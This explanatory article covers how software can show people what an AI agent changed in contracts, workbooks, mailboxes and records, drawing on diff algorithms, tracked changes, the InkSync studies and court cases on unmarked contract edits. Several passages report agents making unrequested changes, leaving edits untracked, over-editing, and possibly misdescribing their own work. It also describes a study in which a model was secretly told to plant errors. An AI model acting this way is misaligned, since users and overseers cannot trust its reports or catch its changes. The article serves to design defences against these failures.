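# Showing people what an AI agent changed in their documents, spreadsheets, email and records

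## Why is it hard to see what an agent changed outside code?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in a person's software, such as editing a file or sending a message. Programmers who let an agent edit their files can check the result with methods they have used for decades to review each other's work. Lawyers, accountants and office managers now give agents similar access to contracts, workbooks, mailboxes and customer records, but few of them have comparable methods. Changes are hard for them to see partly because of what their software displays and partly because of what it records, since it can show a change only if it has kept some trace of what was there before.

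In this invented example, a bakery buys 200 tonnes of flour a year. Its purchasing manager and the mill have agreed to raise the price from €500 to €520 a tonne and extend the payment period from 30 to 45 days. The manager asks an agent to update the supply contract, the price workbook behind it, and the record of a hotel customer whose bread price is tied to the price of flour. The manager also asks it to write to the mill and the hotel. The agent finishes all of this in ten minutes.

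| Place | Changes the manager asked for | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Price in clause 4; payment period in clause 7 | A corrected cross-reference; a notice period of 45 days instead of 30 in clause 11; a link that opens the file to anyone who has it |
| Price workbook | The flour price, typed into one cell | New results in 340 cells that depend on the price; the typed number 104,000 where a formula used to work out the yearly flour cost |
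| Customer record | The hotel's bread price | A new billing contact, copied from the signature of a recent email; an automatic price notice to the hotel's accounts office |
| Mailbox | One email to the mill, with the contract attached; one to the hotel | The mill's original message, now in the archive instead of the inbox |

The manager would welcome some of the changes in the right-hand column. The cross-reference was wrong before, and the 340 results are supposed to change with the price. But the agent also replaced "30 days" with "45 days" throughout the contract, so the bakery must now give fifteen more days' notice if it wants to leave. This is an unwanted change, meaning one the user would reject if they saw and understood it, whether or not it was part of the task. Even an email the manager asked for can be unwanted, for example if it tells the hotel what the bakery pays the mill.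 The manager can also see a change without understanding it. For example, 104,000 is the correct yearly cost, so looking at it doesn't reveal that the cell will no longer update when the price changes.

People also miss changes made by other people. *A framework for asynchronous change awareness in collaborative documents and workspaces* (Tam and Greenberg, 2006) describes a case in Canmore, Canada, where town officials and developers passed the plan for a housing estate back and forth. In one version, the developers added a gate across the main entrance. The officials approved that version without noticing the gate, and the town found out only after it was built. The developers insisted that they had hidden nothing and had told a member of staff. The officials said the gate was a visually small item in a complex plan with many other changes.

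### What programmers have

A programmer in the manager's position would start from a diff, which is a list of differences computed by comparing two versions. *An Algorithm for Differential File Comparison* (Hunt and McIlroy, 1976) describes the program that gave the list its name. Given two text files, the program looks for the smallest set of line changes that turns one into the other. In the paper's example, the first file has the seven lines a, b, c, d, e, f, g and the second has w, a, b, x, y, z, e. The output amounts to three instructions: add w at the top, change c and d into x, y and z, and delete f and g.

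Finding the fewest changed lines is the same problem as keeping the most unchanged ones. So the program searches for the longest sequence of lines that occurs in both files in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here that sequence is a, b, e. Write $P_{i,j}$ for its length when one looks only at the first $i$ lines of one file and the first $j$ lines of the other. Then $P_{i,j}$ is 0 if $i$ or $j$ is 0, and otherwise

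$$P_{i,j} = \begin{cases} 1 + P_{i-1,j-1} & \text{if line } i \text{ equals line } j \\ \max(P_{i-1,j},\, P_{i,j-1}) & \text{if not.} \end{cases}$$

Working through all pairs gives the length, and tracing the steps backwards gives the lines. (Hunt and McIlroy's program takes a faster route to the same answer.)

This calculation uses only the two files, so the result does not depend on anybody's account of the edits. That is useful when the editor is an agent that may describe its own work wrongly. The calculation compares whole lines, which either match or don't, so changing a single digit counts as much as rewriting the line. A display's granularity is the size of the unit in which it shows a change, which can be a word, a paragraph, a cell, a column, a record or a whole task. Lines work well for code because programmers tend to put about one instruction on each.

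Software teams also have a procedure for reviewing diffs. At Google, by its own account, an engineer writes a change in a separate workspace and uploads it with a description. Colleagues read the diff and comment on it, and the change can enter the shared code only after one of them marks it "looks good to me". It also needs approval from an owner of that part of the code and from someone who has completed the company's training in its programming language, though one person often fills several of these roles. Google requires this review for almost every change, however small, and keeps a record of it. Under Microsoft's *Reviewer Guidance*, reviewers should read every changed line and work from a list of common errors that the team maintains for each language.

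Software can enforce the wait. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains how a team can block merging, the step that adds a change to the main version, until reviewers approve. GitHub stores the diff at the moment of approval, and a team can have it cancel the approval if the diff later changes, so that nobody adds unread lines to an approved change. These protections are optional, and administrators can bypass them unless the team decides otherwise. A reader also can't always tell from a changed line what the program will do when it runs, which is one reason programmers write automated tests. Still, programmers get plain text in lines, a reader who knows what to look for, and a delay before the change takes effect.

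### What the bakery lacks

A Word file is a compressed bundle of text, styles and layout instructions. Git, the version-control program that most programmers use, normally reports little more than that two such "Binary files" differ. Converting both versions to plain text makes the words comparable but discards the formatting. Because a paragraph usually contains no line breaks, a line-by-line comparison then marks an entire two-hundred-word clause as different when only a 30 has changed to 45. Comparing word by word isolates the change, but Ink & Switch (2024), a research lab that built experimental version control for writers, found that prose diffs are often too noisy to review comfortably and give little sense of the whole. A reader may not notice a formatting change even on the finished page. *WordInferBench* (2026), a test of agents that edit Word files, lists line spacing among the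 attributes whose changes are barely perceptible.

In *StagedWorkspace*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) point out that tools for code assume "line-addressable text", which mixed office files do not offer. Their workspace for agents therefore uses different units for different formats: lines for text, rows and cells for spreadsheets, slides for presentations, and before-and-after previews for files that allow nothing finer. But spreadsheet cells depend on one another. Comparing the values in the bakery's workbook shows several hundred changed cells, nearly all of them changed by one typed price. If the comparison covers only what somebody typed or wrote as a formula, it shows two changes but leaves out the effect on the bakery's margins. Ink & Switch ran into this problem when they tried their system on a spreadsheet, and they describe separating hand-edited cells from recalculated ones as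 a challenge.

A mailbox contains hardly any text that can be compared with an earlier version. Under RFC3501, the standard mail programs use to read messages on a server, the text of a stored message "must never change" (Section 2.3.1.1, as quoted in Microsoft's documentation). Microsoft adds that some other ways of accessing its mail server do alter messages, which then count as new ones. A mailbox changes mainly because messages arrive, leave, move or are flagged. A before-and-after comparison would correctly list two new items in the bakery's sent folder and one that has moved. It would not help the manager judge the two emails, because neither has an earlier version. The manager needs to compare them with what he or she would have written, which isn't recorded in any file.

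The customer record did have an earlier version, but the software may have discarded it. Ink & Switch note that common databases hold a current snapshot of the data and little or no history. Once the agent has overwritten the billing contact, the old name is gone unless the business system keeps a separate log. Programmers rarely have this problem because their tools keep a version history, which stores earlier states of a file that a user can open or restore. Many office programs keep one for documents. Someone or something must still compare the states to produce a diff, and the number of states can be a nuisance. In their own writing, Ink & Switch sometimes wanted to see several days of edits by many people together, and at other times small edits by one author.

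Comparing two stored states shows only the net result. Tam and Greenberg distinguish this outcome from the process, the steps that led to it, and remark that a busy newspaper editor wants only the outcome of a reporter's drafts. For an agent, the steps can matter too. If the agent had opened the contract to anyone with the link and closed it again a minute later, the two versions would show no difference in access, though a stranger might have read the file in between.

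Documents, spreadsheets, email and records have no trained reader checking the changes. The manager knows the flour trade and can judge the new price better than any engineer could, but has no list of typical errors and no duty to read every changed clause. There is also usually little delay before a change takes effect. Ink & Switch contrast programmers' version control, in which people save a change deliberately and attach a message, with web and mobile apps, which typically save everything immediately. Tracked changes, the marked insertions and deletions that a reader can accept or reject, restore some of the delay inside a document, but there is none once an email has been sent outside the company.

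It can also be hard to see who or what made a change, including whether an AI did. The part of a change record that shows this is called attribution. Tam and Greenberg list it among six things people ask about a change, along with where, what, how, when and why. They cite earlier work suggesting that writers are less concerned with inspecting edits by a co-author they have long known than edits by a less trustworthy one. If the agent works through the manager's login, and the software logs only the login, the record credits the manager with everything. This misleads a colleague who would check an agent's edits but accept the manager's without checking. Designers can avoid this by recording the agent separately. In the Ink & Switch prototype, an AI editor appears in the history under its own name, and Hua and colleagues log the actor with each file operation.

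### Three layers of change

The bakery's changes also differ in how easy they are to see. Some are in the visible content, the words and numbers a person reads, such as the price in clause 4, the notice period in clause 11 and the billing contact. Others are in computed results, which the software derives from other data, such as the 340 recalculated cells or an automatically numbered cross-reference. The rest are in settings, which control how a file looks or behaves and who can access it. These include line spacing, a hidden column, a mail-forwarding rule and the link that opened the contract to anyone.

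A formula belongs to both of the first two layers, since a person wrote it but the grid normally displays only its result. The typed 104,000 therefore looks the same as a formula's result. If the manager puts the flour price back to €500, the intact formulas update, but the yearly cost stays at 104,000 when it should return to 100,000. The manager could also read every clause carefully and miss the sharing link, because it alters no word or number in the contract.

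### What a user wants to know

The manager looking at any display of an agent's work needs to find out what changed, whether the change is what they asked for, and whether it can be undone. Software can identify what changed by comparing the earlier and current states, but only to the extent that it kept the earlier state and checks all three layers.

Judging whether a change matches the request requires knowing both, and a diff shows only the change. Under Google's procedure, the author's description accompanies the diff, and a colleague confirms that the code does what the author claims. In 2006, Tam and Greenberg doubted that a computer could work out why someone made a change, and expected authors to supply the reasons. A language model can now write an explanation in seconds, but it may be wrong, and the manager still has to compare it with the request. In the bakery's contract, a diff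 would show the same change in clauses 7 and 11, from 30 to 45. Only someone who remembers the agreement with the mill can tell that one is right and the other is wrong.

Undoing a change is harder than clicking an undo button. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration: the earlier state was recorded in full, the person can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed version. A log of changes may meet only the first. Restoring a file can also do harm, because putting back this morning's copy of a workbook erases whatever a colleague has added since. The paper treats changed access rights, disclosure and the automatic actions triggered by an edit as separate effects, which a saved copy of a private file does not cover.

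When a change cannot be undone, another action may make up for it. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can revise work already under way, gives the example of sending a correction after an email has gone out. *Task-State Governance* (2026) likewise separates actions that a later action can offset from those that nothing can reverse, such as a completed payment. Its interface marks the difference so that users do not mistake a partial rollback for a complete one. The manager can set the notice period in the bakery's file back to 30 days in a few seconds, but the mill has had the 45-day version since the agent sent its email and may already have signed it.

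## How can edits to a text document be shown?

A word processor can show edits by comparing the text before and after, or by recording each edit as somebody makes it, which is how tracked changes work. The two may look identical on the page, with old words struck through and new ones underlined. A comparison needs the earlier version and doesn't show who made the edits. A recording leaves out any edit that the editor didn't mark, whether that editor was a person typing in Word or an agent changing the file directly.

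### Comparing two versions

The calculation is the same one Hunt and McIlroy's program performs on lines of code, but it is applied to smaller units, such as words. Suppose the bakery's contract says that the mill "shall deliver within 30 days", and an agent changes this to "may deliver within 60 days". The program splits both versions into words, then fills in a grid to find the longest series of words that both share in the same order, known as the longest common subsequence. Each cell holds the length of the longest such series between the old words up to its row and the new words up to its column.

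| | may | deliver | within | 60 | days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| deliver | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| within | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| days | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The 3 in the bottom corner is the number of unchanged words ("deliver", "within" and "days"). The program marks the remaining words in the old version ("shall", "30") as deleted and those in the new version ("may", "60") as inserted.

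Miller and Myers (1985), in *A File Comparison Program*, describe a method for finding the shortest diff, or list of insertions and deletions, that turns one file into another. The method is especially fast when the files differ little, as two drafts of a contract usually do. *The Myers diff algorithm* (2017) points out that deleting all the old text and inserting all the new text is also a valid diff, but a poor one because it conveys so little.

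There can also be more than one shortest edit that turns the old text into the new one. In *Diff Strategies*, Fraser (2006) gives the example of changing "That cartoon" to "That cat cartoon". A character-by-character comparison may show this as an insertion of "cat " before "cartoon", or of "at c" after the "c" in "cartoon". Both insertions are four characters long and produce the right text. To get the first version, Fraser slides the edit sideways until its edges fall on word boundaries.

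### Recording edits as they happen

A Word file stores its text as XML, in which labelled tags surround each piece of content. When change tracking is on, Word wraps new text in an insertion tag and removed text in a deletion tag, so the removed words stay in the file until somebody accepts the deletion. A moved paragraph gets one tag at its old location and another at its new one. A formatting change gets a tag that holds the earlier formatting. The file standard, as reproduced in docx4java's *Revisions*, requires only a type and an identifier for each tracked change. The author and date are optional, so a valid file may not record who made a change or when.

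Accepting an insertion removes the tags and keeps the text, while accepting a deletion removes both. White (2009), in *Accepting Revisions in Open XML Word-Processing Documents*, counts more than 40 kinds of tag that a program has to handle. Some edits were never tagged. Word 2007 notified users that it did not track merged, inserted or deleted table cells. White produced the missing marks by copying the document, merging cells in the copy, and running Word's Compare command on the two files.

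Word's legal blackline command normally shows the differences between two documents as tracked changes in a third, according to Microsoft's *Compare document differences using the legal blackline option*. Word first accepts any tracked changes already in the original. A colleague's pending edit then becomes part of the starting text, and a reader could mistake it for agreed wording.

An agent that edits a Word document's XML directly bypasses Word's own tracking, so it has to write the tags that mark insertions and deletions itself. *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026) describes an agent that had to resolve tracked changes by two editors in a news article. Working on the raw XML, the agent rebuilt these tags over a dozen steps and produced a malformed comments file. With a tool that listed the changes by number, it accepted eight and rejected six in a single call.

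The worse mistake is to change text without tagging the change, because the new words then look as if they had always been there. A Smithery copy of Anthropic's instructions to its Claude models for Word files describes this as "easy to do by accident". The instructions include a check that compares the edited file with the original and reports any text that changed without a tag. Any agent that writes its own tracked changes needs a similar check.

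### One clause at three granularities

The same edit to the delivery clause looks different depending on the unit. In this table, deleted text is struck through and inserted text is bold.

| Unit | Markup |
|---|---|
| Character | ~~sh~~**m**a~~ll~~**y** deliver within ~~3~~**6**0 days |
| Word | ~~shall~~ **may** deliver within ~~30~~ **60** days |
| Paragraph | ~~shall deliver within 30 days~~ **may deliver within 60 days** |

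The character version marks the least text but is the hardest to read, because it shows the change from "shall" to "may" as four letters deleted and two added, and people read whole words. Word-level marking shows two replacements, and it is the default in Word's Compare command, according to the training company TeachUcomp. The paragraph version marks every word. That is tolerable with five words, but in a clause of two hundred, the manager would have to closely compare two hundred struck-out words with the two hundred new ones that follow to find the two that differ.

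Even good word-level markup makes every change look equally important. Clio, which sells software to law firms, warns that Word shows a change from "shall" to "may" much as it shows a change of font. But that change makes delivery optional for the mill, and if the mill doesn't have to deliver, the change from 30 to 60 days hardly matters.

### When a model rewrites the passage

When a user asks a language model to change a clause, the model often writes out the whole clause again, including the words that should stay. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) describes this full regeneration as the common approach in code editing. If the software replaces the old clause with the new one while Track Changes is on, Word records one long deletion and one long insertion. The markup looks like a complete rewrite even if the model changed only two words.

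A tool can fix this without calling the model again by comparing the old paragraph with the new one word by word and tagging only the words that differ. A comparison function documented in Chromium's source code, for instance, treats each word and punctuation mark as a unit and ignores spacing. Anthropic seeks the same result by instructing Claude, in its guidance for Word files, to mark only text that changes, on the grounds that repeating unchanged text makes edits harder to review. The fuller copy of the guidance on Playbooks gives the order as unchanged text, deletion, insertion, unchanged text.

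Recomputing the diff fixes the display, but it doesn't help if the model actually changed more than it should have. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) calls this overcorrection and links it to how models are pretrained. In the task it studies, a model should fix clear errors and leave the style alone. The task's standard tests penalise a wrong correction more heavily than a missed error, which seems the right priority for a contract too.

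The best measurements of excess editing come from code. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted bugs in 400 programming problems, so they knew the smallest possible fix for each. Even strong models such as GPT-5.5 rewrote more than they needed to. An instruction to preserve the existing code cut average excess editing by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131 on the paper's distance measure, and the share of correct fixes rose by 2.3 percentage points. Larger models and longer reasoning did not reliably produce the same gain. It is unclear whether such an instruction would work as well on contracts, but trying it only requires adding a sentence to the prompt.

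A minimal diff is the wrong thing to show when the model has rewritten most of a paragraph. Fraser compares a line from Gilbert and Sullivan with one from "Jabberwocky". A character-level diff keeps scattered letters that the two lines share, and a word-level diff still keeps a meaningless "the". Fraser calls these coincidental matches "chaff" and treats any unchanged stretch as changed if it is no longer than the changes on either side of it. In the delivery clause, this rule ignores the "a" that "shall" and "may" share and shows a single replacement, but it leaves "deliver within" unmarked because that stretch is long enough. According to Docs.rs' *Dissimilar*, a comparison library with this sort of clean-up was built for Google Docs in 2006. If the clean-up merges too many neighbouring changes, the whole paragraph is marked as changed again.

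### Moved and reformatted text

A longest common subsequence keeps its units in order, so it cannot represent a move. If the agent moves the delivery clause from page 2 to page 9, a plain diff shows a deletion on page 2 and an insertion on page 9. Fraser notes that large shifts are usually easier for readers to understand when the software reports them as moves. Word's format can record moves, but according to docx4java's *moveTo (Move Destination Paragraph)*, text marked as moved counts as a plain insertion if the file has no matching source.

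A clause that both moves and changes is hard to show clearly. Draftable, which sells a competing comparison tool, says that Word's Compare recognises a move only when the paragraph is otherwise unchanged. If that is right, and an agent moved the delivery clause and also changed 30 to 60, the manager would see what looks like a new clause on page 9, with no separate mark on the changed number.

Reformatting can also hide a change of wording. End Point Dev (2022) shows a plain-text paragraph with a few altered words and shifted line breaks. A line-by-line diff marked every line, which made it almost impossible to spot that "the" had become "thy". A word-level diff solved the problem. The same thing can happen in a Word file when an agent restyles every heading while correcting one date. Word's Compare tool can exclude formatting, so the manager can check the wording first and then run a second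 comparison for the appearance.

### Inline marks, two columns or a clean copy

Inline marks keep each change inside its sentence, which suits a clause with two replacements. They become hard to follow when an edit touches every line, because the reader has to skip the struck-out words to read the new sentence. A side-by-side view keeps both versions readable but takes up twice the width and makes the reader look back and forth. *TreeWriter* (2026), a writing tool for long documents, combines the two in a dialogue box that shows the original on the left and a marked-up version on the right before any AI edit takes effect.

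The third option is a clean copy with a separate list of changes. It is the easiest to read as a finished text, so it is the best for checking that a clause still makes sense. But the copy doesn't show where the changes are, so readers are very unlikely to notice one that is missing from the list. Word's No Markup view provides the clean copy without the list. Microsoft warns that this view hides the marks only temporarily and that they reappear when someone next opens the document. If the mill is the next to open it, the mill could see them.

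For people who use a screen reader, software that reads the display aloud, colour and strikethrough are useless unless the program also exposes the change as text. Word's tags name the type of change, which the software can read out. Whole-paragraph markup must be far harder to follow by ear than by eye, since the listener hears the entire old paragraph, then the entire new one, and has to compare them from memory. A list that describes each change in a sentence avoids this. Little research has addressed the problem directly, but one exception is Diffscriber, a 2022 system that detects differences between versions of a slide and describes them in plain language, so that visually impaired colleagues can help review a presentation.

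Slides need a different display for sighted people too, because many edits to them change position, colour or size but no words. *ECHO* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows the edit as a plan before it happens. The user clicks an element and types an instruction. The system then lists the proposed operations with a short explanation, and nothing changes until the user confirms. Fourteen people prepared a five-slide academic talk twice, once with ECHO and once with PowerPoint and ChatGPT in separate windows. ECHO cut the average time from 17.8 to 13.2 minutes and the reported workload from 82.6 to 65.4 out of 100. In a separate test on 11 presentations, undoing a large batch of edits restored every file byte for byte.

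The confirmation step is needed because in another test ECHO picked the right element for only 55% to 85% of instructions, depending on the model. It is unclear how well people catch these mistakes, since Fu and colleagues did not plant bad plans to find out. ECHO's speed may also come as much from ending the copying between windows as from the plan. A list of operations shows people the result less clearly than the slide itself would. Participants used undo 1.7 times per task, typically because an element they had agreed to move ended up somewhere slightly different from what they had pictured.

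### InkSync and its two studies

The most detailed evidence on showing a model's edits inside a text comes from *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023), which began with a survey of 64 professional workers. When a chatbot returned a revised document, most respondents said they worked the changes into their draft by hand, and 17% said they copied the whole new version. The researchers then built InkSync, an editor that requests a list of edits from the model instead of a new draft.

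InkSync represents each suggested change as an executable edit, which the editor can carry out directly. Each edit contains a passage copied exactly from the draft, its replacement, and a flag that marks new information. For example, an edit might replace "Lets plan a trip too Paris." with "Let's plan a trip to Paris." If the passage doesn't occur in the draft, InkSync discards the edit. Otherwise it underlines the passage, works out which words differ, and waits for the author to accept or dismiss the change. InkSync prompts the model for small edits with a little context, so that the author sees "a trip too Paris" rather than just "too".

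Edits can come from a chat, a comment attached to a selected passage, a brainstorming tool that offers several phrasings, or "markers" that run in the background, each checking for one kind of problem, such as typos. The first study used data from 52 people, who each tried three of six interfaces. They had about five minutes per email to make a travel agency's message more formal and tailor it to a customer.

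| Interface | Typos and informal phrases left | Tailored suggestions | Emails with a major factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12.9 | 2.9 | 3 of 34 |
| Ordinary chat | 12.8 | 4.3 | 5 of 29 |
| Markers only | 7.0 | 1.5 | 1 of 32 |
| Comments and brainstorming | 12.0 | 5.1 | 5 of 32 |
| Chat with executable edits | 11.6 | 5.5 | 5 of 30 |
| All four components | 5.2 | 4.9 | 3 of 35 |

The two chat rows differ mainly in whether the edits appear in the draft, so comparing them shows the effect of the display. People worked faster with executable edits and rated the suggestions easier to integrate (4.3 against 3.2 out of 5). Their emails were only slightly better, and the difference could be due to chance. Major factual errors were about as common, at 5 of 29 and 5 of 30. The numbers are small and the researchers regard their error counts as a minimum, but the results give no sign that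 seeing the exact words the model proposed helped people judge whether those words were true.

InkSync has three further stages for checking information that comes from the model. In the warn stage, the software flags edits that contain new, unverified information. The model decides which edits to flag, and the researchers agreed with it in 97.5% of 200 cases. In the verify stage, the author can ask for suggested web searches and check the claim before accepting the edit. In the audit stage, after the text is finished, a separate view highlights everything that came from the model, including passages the author accepted and forgot about, and a second person can check each one.

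In the second study, 35 people edited emails about Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia while the researchers secretly instructed the model to insert subtle errors into about half its suggestions. Participants kept 23.4% of the inaccurate edits out of their emails without warnings and verification, and 43.5% with them. When participants then audited emails written with that help, the total caught rose to 73%.

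With verification, people accepted an average of 1.7 inaccurate edits per email, compared with 2.3 without it, according to the paper's table. That is a drop of about a quarter, so the 44% given in the introduction is too high. Practice or growing suspicion may explain part of the drop, because the paper lists the unassisted task first and doesn't mention varying the order. The emails were short, people had been told to check, and each new claim had a warning beside it, yet they still accepted more than half of the errors while editing.

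A contract would be harder to check with InkSync's audit, because a web search can settle whether a zoo in Singapore has closed but not whether the mill agreed to 60 days. For that, the manager would need some record of the agreement, which the audit doesn't supply. The manager would also need the delivery clause's old wording, which the audit view doesn't show because it highlights only text that is still in the document.

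InkSync ran on GPT-4, which returned unusable output about 2% to 5% of the time, and current models are far more capable. Assistants from Microsoft, Google and Anthropic now also edit inside documents, and Claude in Word has what Anthropic calls a tracked changes mode. Research systems since 2023 have mainly refined the display. TreeWriter lets writers revise a suggestion before accepting it, updates the diff to match, and saves accepted versions under descriptive labels. *PaperDebugger* (2025) previews edits inside the online editor Overleaf and gives the reason for each. *Ragged Blocks* (2025) nests overlapping suggestions so that they all stay visible, whereas InkSync showed only the latest. *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (2026) varies the timing, with an assistant that delivers suggestions either one by one as the person writes or in a batch. Its prompt for the one-by-one version specifies "the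 smallest possible text span", much as InkSync's did three years earlier.

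## What can AI editing learn from the rules on unmarked contract changes?

Lawyers on opposite sides of a deal take turns editing the same contract, and each needs to know what the other changed. By custom, whoever edits a draft marks the changes before sending it back, producing a document called a redline. The recipient can then read only the marked changes. An AI agent's user would like to do the same, because rereading a whole contract after each edit uses up much of the time the agent saved. But both can miss a change that isn't marked, and courts and ethics committees have had to decide who should bear the consequences when this happens in contract negotiations.

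### How lawyers exchange drafts

The Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* quotes a professional standard under which lawyers exchanging drafts identify every change from the previous draft, either in the document or by explicitly telling the other side. If they add something the parties have not agreed to, they say so in writing. The Illinois conduct rules do not require this, but the committee thought that fairness required lawyers to identify substantive changes.

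Word's "Just Mine" setting tracks one person's edits and lets everyone else choose whether to track theirs (UNC ITS, *New Microsoft Word updates to fuel your collaboration*, 2023). One redline can therefore contain both marked and unmarked edits, so a careful recipient keeps a copy of the last agreed draft and compares the new one with it instead of relying on the other side's marks.

When Google (2019) added a comparison tool to Google Docs, it suggested using the tool in contract negotiations to check the final version against the first. Users had to convert Word files before comparing them. McNeal (2026) reported in *Google Docs solves its Compare tool clutter problem with Word doc support* that Google removed this step in November 2026, including for personal accounts. The bakery's purchasing manager can now run the same basic check as a lawyer without buying the software law firms use.

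The manager would need to know that the tool, like Word's Compare command, treats pending suggestions as already accepted. It also labels the differences with whatever name the user types in, so the name beside a change is not evidence of who made it.

### A retyped release

*Hand v. Dayton-Hudson* (1985), decided by the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, involved a change that its author had hidden on purpose. John Hand, a lawyer, lost his job at Dayton-Hudson in 1982. The company offered him $38,000 to sign a release, a promise to give up any legal claims against it. Hand retyped the release on the same model of typewriter, with identical headings and paragraphs, and added an exception for claims of age discrimination and breach of contract. The company's representative signed it, and Hand later sued on both grounds.

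Hand admitted that he had wanted to "turn the tables" on the company. The judges held that he committed fraud by not mentioning the changes. A contract ordinarily binds people who sign it without reading it, but Michigan law makes an exception if the other side used a trick to keep them from reading. The appeals court also approved reformation, a remedy in which a court corrects a contract's wording. The corrected release matched the one the company thought it was signing, so Hand lost both claims. One of the three judges accepted the result but doubted that Michigan law allowed reformation, and was more confident that the company could have cancelled the release and recovered its money.

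### Nine unmarked words

*Hennig v. Ahearn*, a 1999 Wisconsin Court of Appeals case, is closer to ordinary office life. Douglas Hennig ran a company that its majority owner wanted to sell. The owner's president, Lance Ahearn, offered Hennig a percentage of the proceeds for helping with the sale and staying on. Their lawyers exchanged five drafts in two weeks, each with its changes highlighted. Ahearn then had second thoughts and, without telling his own lawyer, changed the definition of the proceeds. He gave Hennig a signed final version with no changes marked.

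In the middle of a paragraph-long definition, Ahearn had added "investment in common stock and additional paid in capital" to the list of deductions. These nine words reduced the sum on which the company calculated Hennig's percentage. In Ahearn's original offer, the percentage also rose with that sum, from 3% to 5.5%, so a smaller sum could mean a lower percentage. Hennig had expected $303,979, but the company told him he would get $86,880.

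Hennig and his lawyer both checked that the final version contained the changes Hennig had asked for, and they struck out two unnecessary sentences in another paragraph. Neither reread the whole agreement, which was five pages long. Similarly, an agent's user could easily see that the requested change is there and stop looking.

The trial judge dismissed the case because the new terms were on the page for Hennig to read. The appeals court disagreed and sent the case back for trial. It relied on a rule that someone in a business deal must speak up if they know that the other party is mistaken about a basic fact and would reasonably expect to be told. That expectation can come from the customs of the trade or from how the parties have dealt with each other, and two weeks of highlighted drafts might have created it. The judges also wrote that business deals would take much more time and money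 if everyone had to reread every word of every draft to catch a hidden change.

The court did not find that Ahearn had cheated. A jury would have to decide whom to believe, because Ahearn testified that he had delivered the document in person as a new take-it-or-leave-it offer and told Hennig to read it.

### The duty to read and the duty not to conceal

Courts expect people to read what they sign, since otherwise anyone could escape a bad bargain by claiming not to have read it. They also try to stop people from profiting from someone else's mistake when they caused or noticed it. Courts have mostly reconciled these aims by asking what each side knew, and they forgive a good deal of careless reading. Under the Wisconsin Court of Appeals' test for reformation, Hennig had to show by clear and convincing evidence that he was mistaken about the contract's contents, that Ahearn knew this and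 did nothing, and that a cursory look would not have revealed the change.

The same approach can apply when nobody set out to hide anything. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery reforms scriveners error imposes attorneys fees on attorney staying knowingly silent* (2012) describes a Delaware dispute in which a drafting slip in several real estate agreements entitled one partner, Scion, to incentive pay even if the ventures lost money. In *Scion Breckenridge Managing Member, LLC v. ASB Allegiance Real Estate Fund* (2013), the Delaware Supreme Court approved correcting the agreements because one side had made a mistake and the other had knowingly kept quiet. Careless reading would block a correction only if it was bad enough to amount to bad faith. It may still matter to someone who wants to cancel the whole contract, according to the law firm Morris James' note *Supreme Court Sets Reformation Rules*.

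Suppose the mill signs the contract in which the bakery's agent changed the notice period from 30 to 45 days. Under rules like these, the bakery could ask a court to restore the 30 days if the mill had noticed the mistake and said nothing, or if both sides had believed the notice period was unchanged. But a 15-day difference is hardly worth a lawsuit, and the bakery would have to prove what the mill knew or believed.

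### What the ethics rules add

Lawyers can also face professional discipline. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules that state bars use as a guide. Rule 4.1 forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to anyone other than the client. It also requires disclosure when silence would assist a client's crime or fraud, unless the duty of confidentiality prevents it. Rule 8.4(c) prohibits dishonesty, fraud, deceit and misrepresentation. Both rules are general, so committees have had to work out how they apply to contract drafts.

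In ABA Informal Opinion 86-1518, the lawyer for one side, B, prepares the final contract and accidentally leaves out an important provision that both sides had agreed to, which helps the other side, A. According to the notes in the State Bar of California's *Formal Opinion Interim No. 11-0002*, the ABA committee concluded that A's lawyer should contact B's lawyer to correct the error. A's lawyer needn't ask A first, because A had already agreed to the provision. A Maryland committee took the opposite view, according to a summary by Maryland Courts, which says that A's lawyer should tell A about the omission and must keep quiet if A says so.

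California's Formal Opinion 2013-189, reproduced in Ezel's *CABAR 2013-05-20*, deals with a faulty redline. In its invented example, a buyer pays $5 million for a company, and the seller promises not to compete with it. If the seller breaks the promise, the buyer can recover only the part of the price that the contract assigns to that promise. The first draft assigns it $2 million, but a later draft cuts this to $1, which makes the promise worthless.

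In one version of the story, the buyer's own lawyer makes the change after hearing that the original split is bad for the seller's taxes. The seller's lawyer notices the problem but says nothing. The committee found no violation, because the seller's lawyer hadn't caused the error and the two sides had never agreed on the split.

In the other version, the seller's lawyer makes the change deliberately and doesn't intend to hide it, but sends a redline that doesn't show it. The committee saw nothing unethical in this until the lawyer discovers the defect. From then on, silence "might be" deceit, active concealment or fraud, depending on the facts. (The committee's earlier draft said that it "is" deceit.) If the client forbids disclosure, the lawyer may have to withdraw. The opinion is advisory and does not bind courts.

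More recent guidance covers AI in general terms. NetForLawyers summarises Ethics Opinion 2025-1, from April 2025, which allows lawyers to use generative AI if they understand reasonably well how it works, check its output and protect confidential information. A lawyer who learns that an agent left a change out of a redline would probably be in the same position as the lawyer in California's example, because the error was innocent but keeping quiet about it might not be.

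### Testing the lessons

The first lesson is to mark changes by default, but *Hennig* shows that this can backfire. Hennig and his lawyer had a reason not to reread the sixth version because the previous five drafts had been highlighted. An agent that marks nineteen changes and misses the twentieth may do more harm than one that marks nothing, because the user has learned to trust the marks. So the software should apply the marks itself rather than relying on the agent to do it. Google has made this easier since September 30, 2026 by letting developers have automated tools submit changes to a Google document as suggestions for the user to review (Releasebot, *Google Docs Updates & Release Notes*, 2026), but this helps only if the developer chooses to use it.

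Comparing the edited version with an earlier copy protects the user even if the marks are incomplete, as long as the editor doesn't control the copy. Dayton-Hudson had written the original release, so it could have compared Hand's version with its own. With an AI agent, the software can save a copy before the agent starts and store it where the agent can't change it. Ideally the software also runs the comparison, since an agent that picks the files could pick the wrong ones.

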